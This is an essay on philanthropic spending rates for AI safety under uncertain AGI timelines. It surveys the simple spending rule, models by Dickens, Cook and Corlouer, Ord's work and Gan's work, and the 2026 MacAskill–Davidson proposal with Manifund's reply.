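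The best spending rate depends heavily on the length of the long scenario. At 50% credence in the short scenario, the best rate is 10% if the long scenario averages 15 years, 6.7% if it averages 25, and 3.6% if it averages 50. Other risks to the money reduce this sensitivity, because they discount distant years most. If AGI has a steady yearly chance within each scenario and δ is 2%, the best rate at 50% credence rises from 6.7% to 9.4%.

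An actual forecast shows the same sensitivity. The online post *Timelines to what* reports rough estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which imply about a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research by March 2031. But Greenblatt puts the most important decisions about AI later, giving 15% of their importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036, and 40% to the years after 2036.

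If a funder treats those shares as the odds for when its money stops helping, and measures the wait from the start of 2027, its best spending rate depends mostly on the average date for the final 40%. If that date is 2047, the expected wait is about 11 years and the best rate is 9.3%. If it is 2067, the expected wait is about 19 years and the best rate is 5.3%, even though the median is the same.

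### Whether money does more in short scenarios

The two-scenario table assumes that a given level of funding does the same amount of good per year in both scenarios. A commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* argues instead that work on short timelines has more leverage because fewer people do it, the risks are greater, and researchers can more easily target a world that resembles the present. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes this.

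A funder can apply the rule under either view by adjusting the weights. If money does twice as much good in the short scenario, a 50% credence counts as 67%, and the best rate rises from 6.7% to 8.6%. If money does half as much good there, perhaps because grantees have no time to hire, the credence counts as 33% and the rate falls to 5.5%. So a funder with a 50% credence in the short scenario, who thinks money could do anywhere from half to twice as much good there, should spend between 5% and 9%.

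Even a funder who gives no weight to the short scenario should spend 4% a year, above Cook and Corlouer's 2022 estimate of at most 3% for AI risk funders. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* argues that spending at the time was far below the best schedule even for medium timelines, so pushing for more spending made sense whether or not someone believed in short ones.

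### When years pass without AGI

If AGI doesn't arrive, the funder should lower its credence in the short scenario, because that scenario made an early arrival more likely. Suppose the short scenario means a 20% chance of AGI each year and the long one a 4% chance. A funder who starts with 50% credence in the short scenario will be at 31% after five years without AGI and 17% after ten. Its best spending rate falls from 6.7% to 5.3% and then to 4.6%. For a funder who starts at 90% credence, the best rate falls from 14.3% to 11.2% and then to 8.3% over the same periods.

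This calculation counts only one kind of evidence. If AI systems improved quickly over those five years, the funder could reasonably come to think short timelines more likely. If the funder is sure of the date AGI will arrive, the best spending rate instead rises every year, from 10% with ten years left to 20% with five left.

With logarithmic returns, a funder shouldn't hold money back today just because it expects better forecasts soon. Huang and colleagues compared a retiree whose future death rates are fixed in advance with one who has the same survival odds today but will learn more about their health later. They proved that both should spend the same amount now if their preferences are logarithmic.

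Someone who will learn more about how long they have to live has a reason to save now, since they can spend faster if the news is bad, and a reason to spend now, since they can cut back if the news is good. These two reasons cancel out when η is 1. When η is above 1, this person should spend at least as much now as someone who won't learn more, and when η is below 1, at most as much. The effect was small in the numerical tests.

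### Averaging rates instead of years

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) starts from nearly the same assumptions but concludes that spending should be faster. He wanted to know how much to give each year from his donor-advised fund. He assumed that money would be useless after the singularity, and that if he knew its date he would give equal amounts each year until then. He left out investment returns.

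If AGI were 5 years away, a funder would give 20% of their starting capital a year, and if it were 10 years away, they would give 10%. If both dates are equally likely, they split the money in half and apply one plan to each half, so they give 15% of their starting capital a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

The logarithmic rule averages the years instead. The expected wait is 7.5 years, so the donor gives 13.3% a year at first and 6.7% a year after year 5. If returns are logarithmic, Dickens's method does less good, equivalent to losing a little under 2% of the fund.

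The difference between averaging rates and averaging years grows when the scenarios are further apart. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 5 or exactly 25 years, averaging the rates gives 12% and averaging the years gives 6.7%. The shortest scenario dominates the average of the rates because a short wait produces a very high rate.

Dickens then replaced the two dates with probability curves, each with a median wait of 7 years for AGI. He used a log-normal curve, on which the wait is as likely to be double the median as half of it, and a Pareto curve, which gives more weight to very long waits. With both, it was best to give around 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

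The choice of curve matters much more under the logarithmic rule. A standard Pareto curve with a median of 7 years and a minimum of 3 (the values Dickens used) gives so much weight to very long waits that the average wait is infinite. The best spending rate would be zero with no discounting and about 8% with a δ of 2%. A funder who uses the rule with such a forecast needs a realistic discount rate or a latest possible arrival date.

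Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation, because the absence of a singularity is new information. A commenter argued that he should include investment returns, and suggested that funds betting on AI might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that a few years of exceptional returns are no reason to expect more of them. If returns to spending are logarithmic, this disagreement doesn't affect this year's best spending rate, but it greatly affects how much there will be to give later.

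### A model in which leftover money matters

An earlier model, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021), does not assume that money is useless after AGI. It treats all AI safety donors as one fund that decides once a decade how much to spend on research. In the model, safe AGI requires some unknown total amount of research. If the fund hasn't paid for enough by the time AGI arrives, everyone dies. If it has, humanity survives, and the remaining money produces welfare equal to the logarithm of the amount left.

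Dickens tried three forecasts. The right-hand column of the table gives the simple rule's spending rate, assuming a constant hazard rate with the same median as each forecast and no other discounting.

| Median wait for AGI | Dickens's best yearly rate | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% in the first decade, then 1–2% | 6.9% |
| About 30 years | 3% at its peak | 2.3% |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% | 0.7% |

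He noted that even the most aggressive forecast did not push the rate above 5% a year. However, his yearly figures are a tenth of the share the fund spends over a decade. A fund that spends half its capital in ten years spends about 6.9% of its current capital each year, the same as the simple rule's rate for a ten-year median.

The simple rule and Dickens's model differ greatly when timelines are shorter. The simple rule gives 13.9% for a five-year median, and this figure rises without limit as the median shortens. Dickens's model can't represent a five-year median properly because the fund makes only one decision in that time. Its most aggressive forecast also leaves a 50% chance that AGI takes longer than a decade, so the fund always has a reason to save.

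The value of leftover money lowers the best spending rate further. If AGI were certain to arrive in ten years, a funder following the simple rule would spend its whole fund by then. In Dickens's model the funder would always keep some money, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a safe future with no money left would count as infinitely bad. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and Dickens reports that the funder in that version spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes everything at once, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk.

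William Kiely, a commenter, thought the draft was more reasonable than the revised model. He argued that if friendly AGI secures an enormous future, the money donors have left matters little compared with the chance of reaching that future, and that a model that counts leftover money as valuable will recommend accepting more extinction risk to save some. He suggested splitting the money into one fund for AI safety and another for other causes. Dickens answered that he had no settled view of the world after AGI. He had changed the model because heavy spending on safety would be unsurprising if the fund had nothing else to buy, and shorter timelines still led to faster spending in the new version. That result supports the direction of the effect, but the 5% ceiling is a poor guide for funders who care mainly about preventing extinction, because the new model also values leftover money.

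The fund sometimes spends nothing because of the research requirement. Only the total amount of research matters, and money turns into research instantly at any scale, so doing all the work late carries no penalty. Under the simple rule, the funder always spends something because each year's spending has its own diminishing returns. Dickens acknowledged that real research can't be bought so quickly. The assumption that it can is probably the model's least realistic one for AI safety, where teams take years to form.

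### What early money should buy

How fast a funder should spend also depends on what the money buys. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers when such work is most valuable, and gives one reason to delay it and four to start early.

The reason to delay is that people understand distant threats poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Early research may therefore address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or duplicate what others would have done anyway. An hour of research is likely to achieve more when the danger is close and its details are clearer.

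Other work gains from an early start:

- Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is going in the right direction. A correction helps more if it comes before people have spent years on the wrong thing.
- Self-improvement includes training and better management, which pay off for longer if they happen sooner.
- Growth means work that increases later resources, such as fundraising or recruiting. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred later hours.
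- Serial depth refers to research in which each stage has to wait for the one before. Ord was least certain about this one, since examples from business suggested it required a head start of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that early effort should go mostly to direction and growth, and later effort to specific problems. Specific research in 2014 might plausibly have had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have had ten times as much. He still supported some early research because it shows which risks are credible, attracts academics and gives a movement something to organise around. One commenter added that a movement that only discusses research tends to attract people who like discussing it.

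Ord's advice relied on a long timeline. He cited a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. A field growing by 20% a year takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold. If AGI is five years away, the field can grow to only about two and a half times its current size, so money spent on recruiting has far less time to pay off, and specific research has to begin almost immediately.

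A funder unsure whether AGI is 5 or 25 years away therefore needs to fund work suited to each case. Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work. In Forethought's examples, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if AGI is near, while building an AI safety field in China is more useful if it is far off. But building that field would take a long time, so a funder can't postpone it until short timelines have been ruled out. Research aimed at short timelines also trains people who can move to other problems if AGI takes longer.

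Spending to grow the field makes a spending rate harder to measure. A grant that trains researchers leaves the endowment, so it counts as spending, but it is meant to increase what the field can do later, much like an investment. Dickens adapted his 2021 model to use labour instead of money. He assumed a 2050 median, a field with 1% of the workers it would need, and a 20% yearly return on recruiting and training. The best plan put all labour into building capacity for the next three decades, then moved about 30% per decade into research. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly, and the model again assumes that research can start at full scale whenever it is needed.

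## What do detailed models of AI safety spending recommend?

The simple rule needs only a forecast and a discount rate because it leaves out what the money buys, how long the results last, and how much they improve the chance that AGI goes well. Cook and Corlouer included all three in the model they published in October 2022 through the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could cause extreme suffering.

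Their model has a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. The funder wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Users of the model decide what counts as going well, such as avoiding an existential catastrophe. Money left over after AGI has no value.

### What the money buys

The funder spends on research and influence, and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge about safety, skilled researchers, and safe AI systems that the funder's side can use. Influence is the ability to affect how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws.

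M, R and I are the current amounts of money, research and influence, and the funder chooses x_R and x_I, the yearly spending on research and influence. Three equations give the yearly change in each amount, marked with a prime:

M′ = r·M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^a · R^α − λ_R·R

I′ = x_I^b · I^β · c − λ_I·I

Money grows at the rate r and shrinks by what the funder spends. Research and influence grow with spending, but each also loses a fixed share every year, because findings go out of date and the companies that listen to the funder may fall behind others. Cook supplied a best guess and a 90% range for each input:

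| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money (M) | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of money (r) | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | 5–40% now, 3–15% eventually |
| Returns to research spending (a) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns to influence spending (b) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of existing research on new research (α) | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence on new influence (β) | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
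| Yearly loss of research (λ_R) | 3% | 1–20% |
| Yearly loss of influence (λ_I) | 25% | 15–300% |
| Discount rate (δ) | 2% | 0.5–5% |

With a at 0.3, doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Doubling influence spending produces 1.15 times as much new influence. These exponents correspond to η values of 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence, so returns to each diminish slightly more slowly than under the logarithmic rule.

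Influence builds on itself, because people listen more readily to groups they already trust. It also fades quickly. Half of it is gone in 2.8 years, compared with about 23 years for research. The factor c represents competition. As more groups try to sway AI developers, each dollar buys less influence. Cook guessed that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence as it had in 2015, and he expected that figure to fall eventually to 2%.

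### From money to a chance of success

Research and influence combine into a single measure of how ready the world is for AGI, which the model calls preparedness (Z):

Z = (0.6·R^ρ + 0.4·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how well research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, enough of either can make up for a lack of the other. If ρ is far below zero, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. Cook and Corlouer's best guess is 0.3, because they thought that AI safety was mainly a technical problem but that nobody could solve it without influencing AI developers.

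If AGI arrives when preparedness is Z, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(Z − Z₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness raises the chance of success most when that chance is 50%, and only a little when it is very low or close to certain. The number l sets how steep the curve is. Users set Z₀, the midpoint, by estimating the chance of success if AGI arrived this year.

The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises

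U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−δt) dt,

where p(t) is the forecast probability that AGI arrives at time t. The discount rate δ covers other catastrophes and anything else that would make the funder's work irrelevant. At 2% a year, a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

### Finding the best schedule

As in the formula for a single donor, the best schedule is one that the funder can't improve by moving a dollar to another date or use. Let v_M, v_R and v_I be the amounts that one more unit of money, research or influence at a given date would add to U. At every date with spending on both, the best schedule satisfies

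v_R · a · x_R^(a−1) · R^α = v_I · b · x_I^(b−1) · I^β · c = v_M.

The left side is the gain from spending another dollar on research, the middle is the gain from spending it on influence, and the right side is the value of keeping it. A dollar that is kept earns r, so v_M falls at the rate r. If an extra unit of research were always equally valuable, research spending would rise by r/(1 − a) a year, or about 12% at a return of 8.5%. But an extra unit of research generally becomes less valuable as possible arrival dates pass, which is a reason to spend earlier.

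These equations need a computer to solve because the amounts of money, research and influence are calculated forward from their 2022 values, while the values of extra units are calculated backward from the end date. By the end date, the funder must have spent everything, and more research or influence is worth nothing. Cook and Corlouer's software guesses a complete path and adjusts it until it fits the conditions at both ends. The software may settle on a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so they ran further searches and acknowledged that they might not always have found the best.

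### The recommended rates

Cook and Corlouer tried three forecasts and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the approximate best spending rate, averaged over 2022–2030, with no warning before AGI. Their text gives more than one figure for two of the hard cases, so those cells show ranges.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
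| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

In the medium case, the $4 billion fund would spend about $480 million in the first year with a 2040 median, or $1.2 billion with a 2030 median, if it spent at the average rate. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021.

In the medium cases, these rates are two to three times what the simple rule gives. With a constant hazard rate and a 2% discount rate, that rule gives about 11%, 6% and 4.5% for the three medians. One likely reason for the gap is that influence gets more expensive over time, so a funder who wants influence has to buy it early. Research and influence each get about half the money this decade, and influence spending falls more sharply after 2030.

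A fund can spend at a high rate without shrinking. The growth assumption averages about 14% a year between 2022 and 2030, so a fund that spent 12% every year would have grown to about $4.8 billion by 2030. At 30% a year, it would have fallen to about $1.1 billion.

Cook and Corlouer also compared each best schedule with a constant one that spends 2% of capital a year on research and 2% on influence. The gains are increases in U, the discounted chance of success:

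| Median year for AGI | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

The gain is tiny in the hard case with a 2050 median, partly because the best rate there is close to 4%. These gains are relative, so a 12.3% gain on a small chance of success is probably less than one percentage point. Cook and Corlouer call the figures lower bounds because better schedules may exist. They also found that the best schedule was generally only 5–15% better than spending just each year's investment returns. When money grows at 20%, that strategy means spending very quickly.

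### Why difficulty matters

A harder problem raises the best spending rate under short timelines but lowers it under long ones, probably because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. In the easy case, an extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by 3.75 percentage points at first and by 5 points at the steepest part of the curve. In the hard case, it adds only 0.19 points at first but 1.25 points at the steepest part, more than six times as much.

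A funder with a hard problem therefore achieves little until it has done a great deal of work. If AGI is probably eight years away, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all, but if AGI is probably 28 years away, the funder can invest its money first and spend it later. When the problem is easy, the funder starts near the steep part, so early spending helps soon and there is less reason to save.

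The same reasoning suggests that a field with little money should save. When Cook and Corlouer cut the starting capital to $400 million, the best spending rate fell, and when they raised it to $40 billion, the rate rose sharply. This is sensitive to how much research and influence the field already has. They also calculated the value of U for different amounts of starting money:

| Starting money | U (discounted chance of success) |
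|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 |
| $40 million | 0.044 |
| $400 million | 0.092 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 |

Even a fund of $4 million has some chance of success, because the field already has some research and influence. Each extra dollar adds less as the total rises. Going from $2 billion to $4 billion adds 0.098 to the chance of success, and the next $2 billion adds 0.069. So the S-shaped curve affects when a poor field should spend, but it doesn't make an extra dollar worth less to a poor field than to a rich one.

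None of this means that a small donor should save, because the model's fund is all the money for AI risk.

A funder who expected AGI soon rarely benefited from saving in case it came later. In one exception, the median forecast for AGI was 2030, the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 was 0.1%, the discount rate was 0.5%, and research could largely replace influence. A funder who expected AGI around 2050 benefited from spending quickly when influence was essential and was either fading fast or becoming more expensive.

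### Other inputs that move the rate

Faster investment growth raises the best spending rate in this model, whereas in the formula for a single donor, a higher return lowers the rate when η is below 1. The S-shaped curve is probably the reason again, since a funder who expects to be richer can afford to reach the steep part. A higher discount rate and more slowly diminishing returns also raise spending.

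If research and influence are poor substitutes, the funder has to spend heavily to build up influence, because the field starts with much more research than influence. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which lasts longer.

Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the funder should spend faster both when existing research makes new research cheaper and when it makes new research more expensive. Existing research could make new research cheaper by opening up questions that many people can work on at once, or more expensive by leaving progress dependent on a few hard problems. They hadn't explained why the funder should spend faster in the second case and planned to explore it.

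### Money for a warning period

The main results assume that no fire alarm (a warning period) precedes AGI, but users can add one. Cook guessed that it would last six months, based on how far a less careful company might trail the leader. The funder could spend only about 10% of its money in that time, because it might doubt the warning or have trouble selling assets and making grants quickly.

Cook also expected last-minute money to achieve little per dollar, because people might panic and the most useful technical work might happen inside secure companies that outsiders can't enter. But everyone would know what AGI looked like, and some would be more willing to listen to warnings about it.

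Even so, a six-month warning raised U by 36%, and a one-year warning in which the funder spent 20% of its money raised it by 56%. The best early spending rate also went up, although a chance to spend later sounds like a reason to save. Cook and Corlouer suggested that a warning works like extra money. If last-minute work will lift preparedness towards the steep part of the curve, work done now counts for more. Early research and influence also make last-minute spending more productive.

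These results contain an error. Philip Trammell pointed out in a comment that the value of spending after the warning depends on the unit of money. In millions, $100 million is 100. With the exponent for research before the warning, 100^0.3 is 4.0, about three times the 1.3 from 100^0.05, which uses the exponent for afterwards. In billions, the same sum is 0.1, and the order reverses, with 0.50 before the warning and 0.89 after it.

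Cook later called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed corrected results. He had proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later returns by a constant. The two main tables are unaffected because they assume no spending after a warning, but the gains of 36% and 56% are unreliable. Cook conceded that if good opportunities appear after a warning, the main spending rates are probably too high.

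### A model of people and skills

Cook and Corlouer built another model in which the funder manages a field's whole capacity, including skills, trust and people. The funder can let this capacity grow, initially by 40% a year, or use it up on work that helps immediately, such as putting safety ideas into practice on current AI systems. The results of that work lose about 40% of their value each year.

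In the model, the field should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year if the median AI timeline is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. These figures are hard to compare with a spending rate because a grant to train researchers reduces the fund but increases capacity. The model therefore gives only limited support for spending money faster.

The model also has the field working hardest after the date when AGI is most likely to arrive. One commenter wondered whether this result was odd enough to discredit the model. Cook and Corlouer thought it made sense as long as capacity was growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling. But they acknowledged that their forecasts give almost no probability to AGI arriving in the next few years, and that adding some would raise early spending.

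### Schedules that work under uncertain inputs

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more", and Corlouer didn't necessarily endorse the figures. A commenter suggested a Monte Carlo test, which draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, and Cook added one in November 2022. Investment returns also varied in this test, so a fund could lose money.

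The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards. Cook warned that these results were preliminary and based on few random draws.

These rates are much lower than most rates in the main table, probably because a fixed rate has to suit many forecasts and many decades at once. For a funder who is unsure about the inputs, they are a better guide than 35%, which suits only a funder who is confident that AGI is close and the problem is hard. They are also close to the 5–9% that the simple rule gave for a funder who puts equal weight on short and long timelines.

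The test allowed spending after a warning, with the same returns before and after, so it avoids the worst of the error Trammell found. Cook thought removing the warning would probably raise the best spending rate. But adding a warning had raised it in the main model, so the direction of the effect is still unclear.

### What a better forecast is worth

The gain from correcting a forecast depends on how wrong the old one was. In December 2022, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* applied the model to a funder choosing between two forecasts. The short forecast had a median AGI date of 2027 and a 50% chance of AGI between 2025 and 2030. The medium forecast, from the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of 2039 and a 50% chance between 2030 and 2060.

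Cook calculated how much a funder whose beliefs change would gain, judged by the new beliefs, by switching from the schedule that was best under the old beliefs to the one that is best under the new. Switching raises U by about 40% for a funder who goes from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and by about 20% for a funder who goes the other way. In the model of people and skills, the gains were 45% and 18%.

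These figures suggest that spending too slowly is worse than spending too fast, the opposite of the simple rule's result. But the post is inconsistent, because according to its discussion of the graphs, the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, especially when the problem is hard. Which mistake is worse therefore depends on how hard the problem is and on inputs that nobody knows well.

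It is clearer that a funder loses little by ignoring small changes in forecasts. Adjusting the spending schedule gains little or nothing if the funder's credence in the short forecast moves by less than ten percentage points, and very little if it moves from 40% to 60%. These estimates don't count the cost of changing a budget, which would make following every new forecast even less worthwhile.

### Objections to the model

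Assuming a single funder simplifies the question to an ordinary optimisation problem. Trammell thought this was roughly right for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget without affecting anyone else's choices. Otherwise, each funder has to anticipate how the others will respond, and the mathematics soon becomes unmanageable. He also thought the model's mistakes made its numbers unreliable, though he recommended it as a starting point.

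Cook replied that he had begun the project thinking about funding to prevent extreme suffering, a field with essentially one large funder. He thought the assumption also worked well enough for AI risk as a whole, because the funders share a goal and their work probably doesn't change how much effort AI companies put into safety. But in Trammell's own model, even funders with the same goal spend at different times if they differ in patience.

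Another commenter thought that lowering standards enough to reach the recommended rates would clearly be a terrible idea, and concluded that something in the model had to be wrong. They suggested that very high spending might do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for waste. They also wondered whether funders had already supported every project that seemed worthwhile. Neither can happen in the model, because an extra dollar always does some good.

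Cook and Corlouer acknowledged as a weakness that their model's returns diminish at the same speed in every year, while real funders have too few staff to assess grants and too few projects ready for large sums. Funders can start new projects, so returns might diminish more slowly later, which is a reason to delay some spending. Cook and Corlouer also considered making money achieve more when spending rises slowly, but left this out to keep the model manageable. This omission matters a great deal to a funder who wants to raise its spending rate from 3% to 30%.

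They expected the model's biggest weakness to be its treatment of research that the funder doesn't pay for, especially under long timelines. Leaving out that research is harmless if there is little of it, but if outsiders do most of the work, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that AI systems don't help with safety research, although users can partly account for AI help by setting a higher productivity for last-minute research.

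### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's estimate of starting capital was out of date within weeks. They counted $32.3 billion held by donors in effective altruism and assumed that roughly 15% was for AI risk. Of that total, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Without his money, the same 15% comes to about $2.3 billion. The 20% growth rate also relied on his fortune. Without it, donors' wealth would have grown only about 6% a year since 2015. Both corrections lower the best spending rate.

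Timelines have since shortened. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040 in October 2022, but by July 2026 it was October 2032, about six years away. For a funder who trusts that forecast, the closest match is now the model's column for a 2030 median, which was eight years away when the model came out.

AI safety could also receive far more money than the model assumes. A tenth of the OpenAI Foundation's roughly $130 billion would be more than three times the model's starting capital. More capital raises the best spending rate in the model, but grantees may not be able to use the extra money. Investment growth is just as uncertain. Unspent money in the model triples between 2022 and 2030, while Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) suggests that investors who take AGI seriously could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money.

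Outside research may also have grown. For example, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to make superintelligent AI safe, over four years. Cook wrote that he hoped to publish a version with less funding and shorter timelines, but he does not appear to have done so.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a full successor to this model by October 2026. Dickens's 2026 model covers the same decision but leaves out investment returns and doesn't weigh giving now against giving later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is about how much society should pay to prevent an AI catastrophe. It estimates that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate human extinction would be worth 87.5% of all consumption every year, but doesn't cover how a fund should spread its spending over time.

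The closest recent work on timing concerns computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company over 18 months, as its systems advance from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The company initially uses 50% of its computing power to improve its AI, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers. A regulator can move more computing power to safety, within limits on how much customers lose and how long progress slows.

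When the extra safety work takes computing power from customers, most of that work should happen early relative to customer use, because safety knowledge reduces the danger in every later month. In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan assumes these starting chances and doesn't present them as forecasts.

This supports paying early for research whose results last, as they do in Cook and Corlouer's model. But a donor can invest unspent money and use it later, while a company can't save unused computing power. Gan's result therefore gives donors a reason to start safety research before the fastest progress begins, but it doesn't settle how much money they should hold back for that period.

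## Should donors keep most of their money until AI progress is at its fastest?

Cook and Corlouer guessed that a funder could spend only about a tenth of its money during a warning period before AGI. By contrast, William MacAskill and the AI researcher Tom Davidson argued in July 2026 that large donors should invest now and give most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very quickly.

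They made the case on a podcast by Forethought, the research group where both work, and presented it as early-stage research. Forethought's *Follow our research* page lists the episode as *Should Large Donors Save for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a narrower title that fits the argument better. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, whose newest article is from June 2026, doesn't list a written version. Forethought showed a draft to a few outside readers, and one of them, the charitable funding platform Manifund, published a reply.

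### The case for waiting

The simple rule and Dickens's 2026 model both assume that money stops helping when AGI arrives. MacAskill and Davidson reject that assumption. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) had already explained why donors might have a lot to do at that point. AI that speeds up research could fit a century of technological progress into a few years, and people would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

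The argument doesn't depend on AGI being far away. In 2025, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

Investment growth is a large part of the case for waiting. MacAskill and Davidson consider gains of 10 to 100 times plausible because they think share prices don't yet reflect what AI will do. A tenfold gain requires growth of 26% a year for ten years or 58% a year for five, and a hundredfold gain requires 58% a year for ten. Even 26% is above the rate Cook assumed in 2022.

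The largest holdings would be unlikely to reach the top of that range. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake implies that the company is worth about $500 billion. A hundredfold gain would bring that to $50 trillion, well above the yearly output of the US economy, so it could happen only if AI had already made the economy much larger.

MacAskill and Davidson also expect AI workers to remove the hiring bottleneck. If a charity receives ten times as much money today, it has to recruit, train and manage new staff, which takes years. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. In terms of the earlier models, returns to spending would diminish much more slowly during the explosion than they do now.

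Abundant AI labour would also change relative prices. Work that consists mostly of thinking, such as research or legal advice, would become much cheaper compared with land, energy or factory space. Large institutions would take time to adjust. For example, MacAskill and Davidson think the patent system, which rewards inventors for costly research with a temporary monopoly, stops making sense once research is cheap. They expect donors who adapt faster than large institutions to find bargains for a limited time. They also worry that only a small elite might be able to get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, and a donor might pay for wider access.

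Some of the money would go to what they call differential intellectual development, which means directing AI researchers towards the most useful fields. Their examples include defences against biological threats, information security, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems). They also mention neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics and social choice theory (the study of how groups combine individual preferences).

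### The doubts they raise themselves

MacAskill and Davidson discuss several ways their argument could fail. New donors might crowd out later gifts, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities. Spending too much might attract grifters or distort a field, though this is also a reason not to spend heavily now.

A donor's values may also change during a long wait. One suggestion is that the donor could irrevocably give the money to independent foundations with binding constitutions. This would protect the original purpose, but could make it harder to respond to new forecasts. If the constitution required the trustees to hold the money for an intelligence explosion, they might have to keep holding it even after the evidence favored spending it sooner.

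MacAskill himself worries that funders may learn to give well on a large scale only through experience, with each round of grants depending on the results of the last. No amount of AI labour could speed this up, because although an AI system might design a hundred programmes in a day, someone would still have to wait to see how a new clinic or law worked.

They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that the best current projects can use a small donor's whole gift immediately, so the donor has no hiring problem to wait out. In a post that EA Forum Podcast (2026) distributed in May, a donor argued for giving now because transformative AI was coming very quickly and because money spent now could set up organisations that would use later donations better.

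### Manifund's reply

MacAskill estimated in the draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, according to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026). Manifund thinks it should be 30–50%.

For a $10 billion fund, 5% is $500 million over about three and a half years, or roughly $150 million a year. Manifund's range is $3–5 billion, or roughly $0.9–1.5 billion a year. A US private foundation couldn't easily follow the draft, because the legal minimum payout would require it to give about 17% of its assets over the same period. The draft's plan suits donor-advised funds, public charities, and people who haven't yet given their shares away.

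Manifund accepts that AI investments may do very well, but expects other donors' AI fortunes to grow just as fast and dilute later gifts. It also objects to handing a foundation over to an aligned AI, one that reliably does what people want. To Manifund, giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars and asking them to solve AI safety looks like letting AI take over. It would rather spend while people still hold some power, and use AI systems for the tasks they can already do.

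The two sides agree more than their figures suggest about grants that prepare for later giving. According to Manifund, MacAskill divides a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing, and spending now to be able to give more, faster and better at the crucial time. He thinks the last option will often look best. Manifund replies that ordinary giving has much the same effect, because new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and funders need time to see which grants worked. It doubts that a donor can jump from small sums to huge ones and do it well, and names the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the usual example of someone who has made that jump.

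MacAskill would still fund today's best opportunities, which he put at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks there are far more good opportunities, and its main example is the roughly $20 billion it expects campaigns to spend on the 2026 US elections. This is a poor example for many large funds, because US law bars charities and private foundations from supporting candidates. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own grantmaking programme, so it has an interest in donors giving sooner.

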